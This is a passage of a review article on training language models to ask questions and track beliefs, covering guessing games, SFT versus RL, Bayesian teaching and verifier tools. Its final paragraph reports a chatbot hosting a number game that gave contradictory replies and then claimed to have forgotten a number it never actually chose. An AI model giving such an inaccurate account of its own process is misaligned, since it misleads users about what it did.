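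The number of demonstrations mattered most for long chains. With 150 episodes, SFT had almost learned whether to ask, but it got only 33% of a sample of multi-question requests right. This rose to 71% with all the real episodes and 88% with the synthetic ones added.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy did not train a model on a teacher that names the item immediately, but the untrained model that had to answer at once gives a rough idea of how such a model would perform. It answered about 34% of the ambiguous requests correctly, compared with 97% for the model trained to copy the oracle's questions.

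### What a question costs

The oracle's policy suits a shop where each question lowers the score only slightly. The SFT loss doesn't take the score into account, however, so a needless question and a wrong answer count the same. Suppose only one item is left and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8. The loss is 0.22 wherever the other 0.2 goes. If it goes to a needless question, the expected score drops by 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02 points. If it goes to a wrong item, the expected score drops by 0.2 × 2, or 0.4 points, which is 20 times as much.

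Changing the penalty for each question therefore doesn't change what SFT teaches, unless someone also changes the demonstrations. In an example with four possible jackets, each question halves the number of jackets that remain possible. The table gives the expected reward of three plans under two different penalties.

| Plan | Question costs 0.1 | Question costs 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess now, right 1 time in 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
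| Ask once, then guess between two | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Ask twice, then answer correctly | 0.8 | −0.6 |

The best plan is to ask twice at the lower penalty per question and to guess immediately at the higher one. But if only two jackets are possible, asking is still better at a penalty of 0.8, because it scores 0.2 on average and guessing scores 0. In every case, a model that copied the oracle would ask until one jacket was left.

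Khebour and Krishnaswamy make the general argument but kept the price at 0.1 in every run, so they didn't test it. Their scores do show roughly where the copied policy would stop paying. The average reward is

(2 × accuracy − 1) − price × questions per request

The SFT model is 99.0% accurate and asks 0.43 questions per request, so it would score lower than the untrained model, which never asks, if the penalty for each question were more than about 0.92 points.

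RL includes the penalty for each question in the reward, so it can learn a different policy for a different penalty. But a model that has finished RL training would also need retraining if the penalty changed. SFT could also handle changing penalties if the prompt stated the penalty and the teacher took it into account. The demonstrations would then have to cover a range of penalties, much as Lin and colleagues had to vary the card values. At a penalty of 0.1, the two approaches led to nearly the same policy. BACE learned from rewards, yet over 99% of its decisions followed the oracle's rule of asking while more than one item was left.

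### Copying a reasoner that learns as it goes

The shopping study had only one kind of teacher. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) compared a teacher that already knew the answer with one that had to work it out, and provided perhaps the strongest case for imitation.

In their task, an assistant recommends one of three flights, and a simulated user then reveals which one they prefer. This happens five times, with new flights each time. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each user has fixed preferences about these features, hidden from the assistant, and there are 624 possible sets of preferences.

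One teacher was an oracle that always recommended the flight the user would choose. The other, the Bayesian Assistant, began by treating all 624 sets as equally likely. After each choice, it updated their probabilities by Bayes' rule and used them to recommend a flight. Because simulated users always chose their favourite flight, the update amounted to removing the sets that didn't fit the choice, as in the number game.

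Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 6,240 five-round dialogues from each teacher. The dialogues contained recommendations but no reasoning traces. The table shows how often each model picked the user's favourite among new flights after five rounds. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Model | Untrained | Copied the oracle | Copied the Bayesian Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
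| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian Assistant itself reached 81%. It was often wrong in the early rounds, when it knew little about the user, but copying its answers, including the mistakes, worked better than copying answers that were always correct.

One likely reason is that the student can't predict some of the oracle's answers. After one round, several flights may still be reasonable choices, but the loss rewards the model only for the one this user preferred. The Bayesian Assistant's recommendation depends on the dialogue so far, which gives the student a consistent rule to learn. With enough data, the oracle's answers should average out to the right probabilities. However, training on more examples brought no significant improvement, so a shortage of data may not be the whole explanation.

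The oracle's dialogues also never show a wrong recommendation being corrected, which will happen often when the student makes its own. To test whether mistakes in the data were useful, Qiu and colleagues replaced 40% of the oracle's recommendations with random wrong ones. Gemma's accuracy fell to 45%, so mistakes alone don't explain the Bayesian Assistant's advantage over the oracle. This control was rather harsh, because it put as many errors in the later rounds as in the early ones, whereas the Bayesian Assistant improved over the rounds.

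The skill transferred to tasks outside the training data. On hotel recommendations, Gemma scored 53% after copying the oracle and 66% after copying the Bayesian Assistant. On a shopping task with real product descriptions, it scored 61% and 73% respectively, compared with 54% before training and 84% after training on that task directly. The other two models also scored higher on both tasks after copying the Bayesian Assistant than after copying the oracle, though Qwen's difference in shopping was only three points.

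Qiu and colleagues also tested the models on choices made by 500 people. Every system was less accurate, partly because people didn't always choose in line with the preferences they had stated. The models that had copied the Bayesian Assistant were still more accurate than those that had copied the oracle. They were also more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant itself, whose exact calculations were less robust to inconsistent choices.

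Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined what the better teacher had changed in the two Gemma models. The model that had copied the Bayesian Assistant made the same recommendation as the Assistant 84% of the time, and the model that had copied the oracle did so 69% of the time. The researchers then used simple classifiers to read each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity, and put those beliefs into the Bayesian Assistant's formula for choosing a flight. Agreement rose only slightly for the first model, to 86%, but rose to 78% for the second.

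The oracle's student had therefore learned more about the user than its recommendations showed. Overwriting each model's internal activity with a pattern that represented a different preference gave a similar result. The Bayesian Assistant's student usually changed its recommendations when it should have, with a balanced accuracy of 77%, compared with 52%, close to chance, for the oracle's student. Copying correct answers had taught the model to track the user's preferences to some extent, but not to base its recommendations on what it had learned.

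Teaching beliefs alone has the opposite weakness. Qiu and colleagues also trained Gemma to state the Bayesian Assistant's best estimate of the user's preferences, without any flight recommendations. Accuracy was 79% when a program chose flights from the stated preferences, but only 55% when the model chose for itself. Training on both estimates and recommendations raised the accuracy of the model's own choices to 78%.

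These results show that SFT on outputs can teach a model to update on evidence. But the flight task leaves out choosing questions, which is half of active reasoning, because the user reveals a choice every round whatever the assistant recommends. This also explains why the oracle was a tolerable teacher here. Its students still saw five rounds of evidence per dialogue, whereas a teacher that names the secret number ends the game before there is any evidence to learn from. A model can also often pick the right flight with only approximate beliefs about the user's preferences.

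### Choosing example questions by their results

When no program can calculate the best question, another option is to try several and keep the one that helps most. Ambati, Niu and colleagues (2025) did this for maths and coding problems in *Socratic Students*. A small student model could ask up to five questions of a larger tutor instructed not to reveal the answer.

To build the training data, the researchers generated several possible questions at each turn and got the tutor's reply to each. They then had the student attempt the problem five times after each reply. The question that led to the best results became a demonstration for SFT. They then applied DPO to pairs containing the best question and one of the others.

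The table shows the chance that at least one of five attempts was correct, before and after training on questions the student itself had proposed. All versions also got feedback from the tutor on one attempted solution, at the start for maths and partway through for coding.

| Student and task | After one question, untrained | After one question, trained | After five, untrained | After five, trained |
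|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, maths | 51.2% | 70.6% | 95.5% | 96.2% |
| Mistral 7B, maths | 48.9% | 69.4% | 90.5% | 96.1% |
| Qwen 7B, coding | 51.4% | 54.4% | 67.7% | 67.3% |
| Mistral 7B, coding | 30.7% | 39.4% | 75.6% | 79.0% |

In maths, training mainly made the students faster. It helped Qwen get much further with its first question but gave it almost no advantage by the fifth. Qwen's average gain in coding was not statistically significant. Ambati and colleagues don't report results after SFT alone, so it's unclear how much of the gains came from imitation and how much from DPO.

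It is also unclear how much the students learned about seeking information, because the maths problems already contained all the necessary facts. When the researchers replaced the large tutor with another copy of the untrained Qwen student, the student's results improved about as much over the conversation. Much of the benefit of asking therefore seems to come from working through the problem in writing. In coding, however, weak tutors made the student worse.

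Choosing questions by their results avoids demonstrations that merely sound good, but it can bring back some of the informed teacher's advantage, because the choice depends on a reply the asker had not yet seen. In the number game, it could reward lucky guesses, as AR-Bench's selection rule did. Averaging each guess's result over every secret that is still possible would remove the luck, and a program can calculate that average without knowing the actual secret.

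## Number guessing learned by trial and error

An agent that learns from its own games also makes lucky guesses, but it plays other games in which the same guesses fail, so the luck averages out. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL on a version of the number game (*Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*). Its exact-match score rose from 20.9% to 96.1% with the best of three algorithms, and to 99.7% when training games also ended at the first inconsistent guess.

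### A game with at most nine candidates

In this version, the secret number has three or four different digits, drawn from a set of only four or five. The prompt includes a first guess and the reply to it, and the model then has up to ten turns. Before each guess, it writes out how the replies have changed its belief about the number, a skill AR-Bench's students never practised. The reward is 1 if the model gives the right number at the end and 0 otherwise.

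| Model | Exact match | With games ended at the first inconsistent guess |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 20.9% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 91.6% | 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 61.3% | 91.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSPO | 96.1% | 99.7% |
| o3-mini, no extra training | 95.3% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no extra training | 90.8% | – |

GSPO is a variant of GRPO that limits how much an update can change the probability of a whole output, rather than of each token.

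The reply to the opening guess leaves only a few possible secrets in this game. Suppose the digits run from 1 to 5, the opening guess is 1234 and the reply is "three in place, none misplaced". One digit is wrong and must be replaced by 5, so the secret is 5234, 1534, 1254 or 1235. Zou and colleagues used nine combinations of game size and opening reply. These leave between two and nine candidates, with an average of about five over all the puzzles. In the full game, an average of 931 candidates remain after the opening guess.

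A single random guess from the candidate set would win 24% of these puzzles. The untrained model won slightly fewer, even with up to ten turns. Ten turns are enough to try every candidate, so a player who never repeats a guess and makes only guesses consistent with earlier feedback is certain to win. It hardly matters which consistent guess the player picks, so the game tests almost nothing except belief tracking.

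The test puzzles also closely resemble the training puzzles. The 1,526 training puzzles and 382 test puzzles together make up every possible pairing of an opening guess and a secret in the nine combinations. If puzzles that differ only in their digits are counted as the same, there are 32 different puzzles, and a random split almost certainly put a version of each in the training set. A model that had learned a separate routine for each of the 32 would score as well as one that had learned a general method for eliminating candidates.

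The scores can't be compared directly with the zeros that SFT produced in AR-Bench, because the game is much smaller, the model is Qwen instead of Llama, and the players write out their reasoning. There is also no SFT baseline, and demonstrations from a short program that lists the candidates might have taught Qwen this game just as well.

The smaller game probably made RL possible. GRPO used five attempts per puzzle here. If the model has a 21% chance of winning each puzzle, all five attempts fail on about 31% of puzzles, and the rest can provide a training signal. With a 1% chance, all five fail on about 95% of puzzles. GRPO had made no progress on plain Wordle in Playpen, where the untrained model almost never found the word.

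Zou and colleagues also trained Qwen on AR-Bench's situation puzzles, which they left unchanged. GRPO raised its character-overlap score from 42 to 84, while the Llama model that AR-Bench fine-tuned had scored 39. But the training reward was this same score, and the overlap in whole words reached only 36, so the gain may be weak evidence that the model got better at solving the puzzles.

### Stopping at the first mistake

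To apply the extra rule, a program works out the candidate set after every reply and ends the training game when the model guesses a number outside it. Under this rule, the game that GPT-4o lost in AR-Bench would have ended at its third guess, 1589. The reply to 1567 had been "one in place, one misplaced", so the 1 and the 5 could not both be in place, but 1589 kept both in the same positions. GPT-4o then made 22 more guesses without finding the secret.

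Zou and colleagues measure progress by −log b(s*), where b(s*) is the probability that the agent assigns to the true secret. For a perfect reasoner with n equally likely candidates, this equals log n, so it falls to zero as the reasoner rules out the wrong candidates. They prove that if an agent's errors in updating its belief grow with its distance from the truth, then past some threshold, further turns bring no progress on average.

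A long, aimless ending makes it hard to assign credit for the moves before it. If the model wins three of its five attempts at a puzzle, GRPO gives every move in the two lost attempts an advantage of about −1.22, even a guess that cut nine candidates to two. Ending the game early removes the aimless moves from training and makes the mistake the last move.

The improvement may have another cause. A game that the rule stops presumably earns no reward, so the model can no longer win after an inconsistent guess. Since consistent guessing is certain to win this game, the rule nearly gives the model the winning strategy.

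A different task gives some evidence for both explanations. The agent had to identify hidden logic circuits from a list by testing their outputs. PPO alone reached 61.7%. Ending games at random with a 10% chance per turn raised this to 69.0%, so shorter games may help a little on their own. Ending games after three turns without progress gave 77.8%. Random stopping with a 50% chance per turn gave only 13.2%, because many useful games ended too soon.

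Instability may also partly explain the 30-point gain for GRPO on numbers. Zou and colleagues report that rewards in ordinary RL tended to collapse after partial progress. The gains with the other two algorithms were much smaller, at nine more puzzles out of 382 for PPO and 14 more for GSPO.

The program that tracks the candidates runs only during training, so the GSPO model had to track them itself in the test. It solved 381 of the 382 puzzles. The model had therefore learned some form of belief tracking through RL, at least for very short candidate lists.

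It is doubtful that early stopping would work on longer lists. On the circuit task, the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with lists of 10 candidates and tested it on longer ones. With 30 candidates, accuracy fell from 67.8% to 31.5% after ordinary PPO, and from 86.3% to 35.7% after PPO with early stopping. The benefit of early stopping therefore shrank from 18.5 points to about four. In the full number game, a strict ban on inconsistent guesses would also rule out some of the best moves, since Tanaka's strategy makes an inconsistent second guess after six of the thirteen replies.

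Zou and colleagues found that early stopping improved Llama-3.1-8B, the model that had failed in AR-Bench, only marginally over ordinary RL. Of the models they compared, it helped most with a Llama model of the same size that had already gone through SFT on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. That model also performed best overall. Imitating written reasoning may therefore have given RL more to build on, although the experiment doesn't show which part of the earlier training mattered.

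### Good questions that earn no reward

RL can also leave an agent asking poor questions, a failure that Zou and colleagues (2026) call information self-locking. A good question earns more reward than a useless one only if the agent uses the answer well enough to improve the outcome. If the agent ignores the answers, training doesn't favour good questions. Poor questions, in turn, give the agent little evidence from which to learn to update its beliefs.

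Their theory describes the trap with two quantities. I is how much the agent's questions would improve the belief of a perfect reasoner, and C is how much the agent's own belief actually moves towards the truth. When both are small, the improvement from one training step is bounded by

gain in I ≤ η · α · C

gain in C ≤ η · (β₁ · I + β₂ · C)

apart from terms that become negligible for small steps. Here η is the step size, and α, β₁ and β₂ are positive constants that depend on the task. The bound on question quality contains only C, so if the agent makes almost no use of answers, its questions can hardly improve, however large the reward for a correct solution.

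The experiment that kept an agent's questions but replaced its belief updates supports this. With the updates replaced, informative questions became much more closely linked to reward.

In a second experiment, Zou and colleagues did the opposite and removed the information from the answers. In MediQ, the medical task, they replaced all the patient's replies with "unknown".

| Agent | Normal replies | All replies "unknown" | Drop |
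|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 41.25% | 30.50% | 10.75 points |
| After RL | 61.00% | 55.50% | 5.50 points |

RL made the agent more accurate but apparently less dependent on what the patient said. The agent also stuck to its first judgement more often, and its consistency score rose from 78.7 to 92.8. The change in dependence is not certain. The percentages fit a test of 400 cases, and if the samples were independent, the two drops would differ by about one standard error. Using the same patients each time would make the comparison somewhat more precise.

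Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that a 30-billion-parameter model answered 60% to 70% of MediQ cases correctly from the initial information alone. An agent can therefore raise its MediQ score by getting better at guessing from that information. This shortcut isn't available in the full number game, because the agent has no information about the number before the first reply.

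To escape the trap, Zou and colleagues added a rough judgement of each step. A question is good if it brings out new information, and a belief update is good if the agent's stated confidence in the right answer rises. In a game with P good steps and N bad ones, their method, AReW, adds λ/P to the advantage of each good step and subtracts λ/N from that of each bad one, where λ sets the strength of the adjustment. These changes sum to zero, so the method moves credit between steps without changing the reward for the game.

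On the hardest version of the task of inferring a user's tastes, Qwen2.5-7B scored 18.3% with PPO alone, 32.0% with feedback on only its questions, and 80.3% with feedback on its belief updates as well, so most of its gain came from feedback on the updates. Llama-3.1-8B scored 11.0%, 73.0% and 77.7% under the same conditions, gaining most from feedback on its questions.

Some of these differences could come from variation between runs. Qwen's score fell from 80.3% to 40.0% when the researchers deliberately reversed 10% of the judgements, but only to 65.0% when they reversed 20%. Reversing more judgements should not raise the score, so chance alone can probably change a single run's score by 25 points.

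### A reward for every question

*ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026) scored each question directly. In its Clue Selector Game, an agent has ten turns to identify a secret number, which is between 1 and 100 in training and can be as high as 200 in the test. The agent asks whether the number has a property, such as being even or above 50, and sends each question to one of five clue holders, each of which covers certain properties. GPT-4o-mini is given the secret number and writes the answers.

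The main reward for a question is the share of the remaining candidates that it removes. Suppose the answer would be "yes" for a fraction p of them. A "yes" then removes the other 1 − p, and a "no" removes p, so the expected share removed is

p · (1 − p) + (1 − p) · p = 2p(1 − p)

A yes-or-no question eliminates the largest share of candidates on average, 50%, when the answer is yes for half of them. With 100 candidates left, asking whether the secret number is 37 eliminates 99% of them if the guess is right, but only about 2% on average. So over many training games, such a question earns very little reward.

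ECHO compares each question's reward with the rewards that parallel attempts earned on the same turn. The researchers also trained a GRPO version that used the same rewards but summed them over the whole game and gave every question the same credit. The two versions differed only in how they assigned credit.

| Player | Games solved | New questions that removed no candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 8.0% | 38.6% |
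| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained offline on Claude's transcripts | 13.3% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO with whole-game credit | 14.7% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ECHO | 45.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 29.8% |
| o3-mini | 27.1% | 29.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.1% | 25.4% |

Giving credit for each question tripled the success rate and halved the share of wasted questions, while giving credit only for the whole game left that share unchanged. ECHO's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 is only about one standard error, so the two should be treated as tied, and Claude had no training on this game. ECHO's gain is still large for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Most of the clues the ECHO model obtained were about ranges, which suggests it had learned something close to repeated halving.

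Eight questions are enough to narrow 200 numbers to one by repeated halving, so 45% is well below what the turn limit allows. The clue holders may contribute to the difficulty, since they answer only certain kinds of question and can make mistakes. Even a reference program that knew the secret number and always chose the question that would remove the most candidates solved only 86.2%.

The offline baseline combined SFT and RL on 100 transcripts from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude had solved only 17% of those games, so the small model's solve rate of 13.3% after training was not far below Claude's. The small model also wasted slightly more of its questions than it had before training. The transcripts contained written reasoning, but they were few and most recorded failures, so the result is another case of weak demonstrations more than a test of how well imitation can work.

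ECHO's prompt lists the remaining candidates on every turn, and a program updates the list, so the model only has to choose a good question and doesn't learn to track beliefs. This may be why written reasoning helped little. The ECHO model wrote reasoning on fewer than 1% of its turns, and GPT-4o solved about a quarter of the games whether or not it reasoned at every step. In the number game, the player has to work out the remaining candidates without this help.

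Nath and colleagues also prove that ignoring replies can greatly reduce a player's chance of winning. They construct a game in which each correct move reveals the bit, 0 or 1, that the player must choose next. A player who uses the replies always wins, but one who knows only the turn number has to guess every bit after the first. Its probability of winning over d turns is at most 2^(1−d), which is 1 in 512 for ten turns.

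### Belief tracking from outside

A program can also keep track of the possibilities while the model plays, without any further training. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) introduced a Battleship game in which one player asks yes-or-no questions about where the ships are, and a partner who can see the board answers. The paper describes several ways to add Bayesian inference to the questioner during play. One keeps a sample of possible solutions, gives more weight to those that fit the answers, and uses them to find informative questions.

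*Teaching AI agents to ask better questions by playing "Battleship"* (MIT News, 2026) reports that this let Llama 4 Scout, a fairly small model, finish in fewer turns than human players in 82% of Battleship games, up from 8%. In Guess Who?, which has one hidden character among 100, Scout's success rate rose from 30% to 72% and GPT-4o's from 62% to 90%. GPT-5, a much stronger model, improved only slightly at Battleship, presumably because it was already tracking the board fairly well.

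Smaller models also struggled to answer questions, often giving wrong answers about a board they could see. Their accuracy rose by an average of 15% when they turned each question into a short Python program and ran it before answering.

BALAR, the teacher in the medical questioning experiment, works on the same principle. Echarghaoui and colleagues used it with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on two of AR-Bench's games, but not on number guessing. In relative terms, it scored 14.6% higher than the best competing method on detective cases and 38.5% higher on situation puzzles. However, they had chosen BALAR's settings using the same cases they scored it on. When they chose the settings on separate cases, BALAR led in four of six comparisons.

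In their medical tests, with a program tracking beliefs, accuracy depended on how each question was chosen. It was 67.9% when the program picked the question with the highest expected information gain, 61.4% when the language model picked from the same list, and 52.1% when the choice was random. Each figure has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the model was probably better than chance at recognising a useful question, and the program may have been better still.

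Battleship and BALAR help models both choose questions and track beliefs, so their gains can't be credited to either skill alone. In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the model chose the moves and a program only checked them. Two agents had to place four to six objects in the right bins, and each had only some of the clues. A clue might be that two objects belong in the same row. The agents could move an object, share a clue or ask for one.

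The demonstrations came from a capable teacher, a planning program that could solve the puzzles. For some of the models, GPT-4o added written reasoning to the moves. In the verified games, the model proposed four moves and played the first one the verifier accepted. The verifier combined known clues, so if A was in the same row as B, and B was in the same row as C, it added that A was in the same row as C. It rejected moves that broke the rules or conflicted with what was known.

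| Players who could share and ask | Solved alone | Solved with the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT on moves only | 27.3% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT with written reasoning | 58.7% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o with written reasoning, no SFT | 51.0% | 80.0% |

After training on good demonstrations with reasoning, an 8-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-4o, but it still misapplied the clues in 38% of its attempts to place an object. Adding the verifier reduced this to 20%. The verifier corrected only 14% of the model's responses, yet this raised the model's success rate by 31 percentage points. The model could often produce a valid move within four tries, but it couldn't reliably identify which of its moves fitted the clues.

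A version of the game without communication shows that a model can score well despite this weakness. Llama fine-tuned on moves alone solved 84.7% of those games, although neither player had enough clues to work out the solution. The players could keep trying bins for up to 30 moves, and about 30% of the model's placements conflicted with the clues it did have. Adding written reasoning to the demonstrations helped when the agents had to combine clues, but it lowered success to 38.3% in this version, where trial and error was enough.

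Models won far more often with Peng and colleagues' verifier or Pedrozo and colleagues' list of remaining cities. In both cases a program worked out what the replies implied, but the model still chose its own moves, which suggests that belief tracking was a large part of what the models lacked. In the Clue Selector Game, however, GPT-4o solved only a quarter of the games even though a program gave it the full candidate list, so knowing what is possible doesn't guarantee a good question.

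### Newer models on deduction games

The small number game is now too easy to test strong models well, because even o3-mini solved nearly all the puzzles without training on them. Researchers have since moved to games with larger or less obvious sets of possibilities.

In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), a model has to discover a hidden rule by testing examples and then guess what the rule is. GPT-5.2-Chat needed an average of 5.6 turns per game, while most models took between 8 and 11. Llama-4-Maverick made almost seven guesses per game and mostly tested examples that fit its current hypothesis, which is a poor way to find out that the hypothesis is wrong. GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5 made about one guess per game, so they generally gathered some evidence before guessing.

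Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 and several open models in August 2026 on problems with a known number of missing facts, k. For example, an animal that can swim might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Separating all four could take three facts, such as whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers, so k is 3. If the animal is a shark, knowing that it has gills is enough to identify it.

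The models nearly always detected that information was missing, but underestimated how much. On logic problems with two missing facts, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. When they had to name the smallest set of facts that would settle the answer, no model was right more than 40% of the time with two missing facts or 20% with three. In the interactive version, they often stopped asking questions before they had enough information.

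The models generally reached the right answer when the researchers supplied all the missing facts, so poor deduction does not explain these logic failures. A bad first question also did little lasting damage. When models asked for a relevant fact on the second turn instead of the first, 12 of 14 still ended up with enough information almost as often, within five percentage points. On the harder problems, it mattered more whether the models kept asking useful questions in later turns.

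In Twenty Questions, by contrast, when Huang and colleagues gave several models the same finished dialogue, the stronger models identified the target more often. Some of the weaker models' losses therefore came from not using answers they already had. Later questions also often failed to separate the few similar targets left after early questions had removed most of the possibilities. Depending on the game, frontier models can evidently still fall short at either asking useful questions or using the answers, although models newer than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 may do better.

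A related problem appears when a chatbot hosts the number game instead of guessing. In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (November 2026), one of the researchers asked ChatGPT's voice mode to think of a number and score guesses. The replies soon contradicted each other, and the assistant then said that it had forgotten the number. It had never written one down, so there was no number to remember. A host with no number can still give believable replies if each one leaves at least one number possible, but it has to keep track of the remaining candidates, as a good guesser does.
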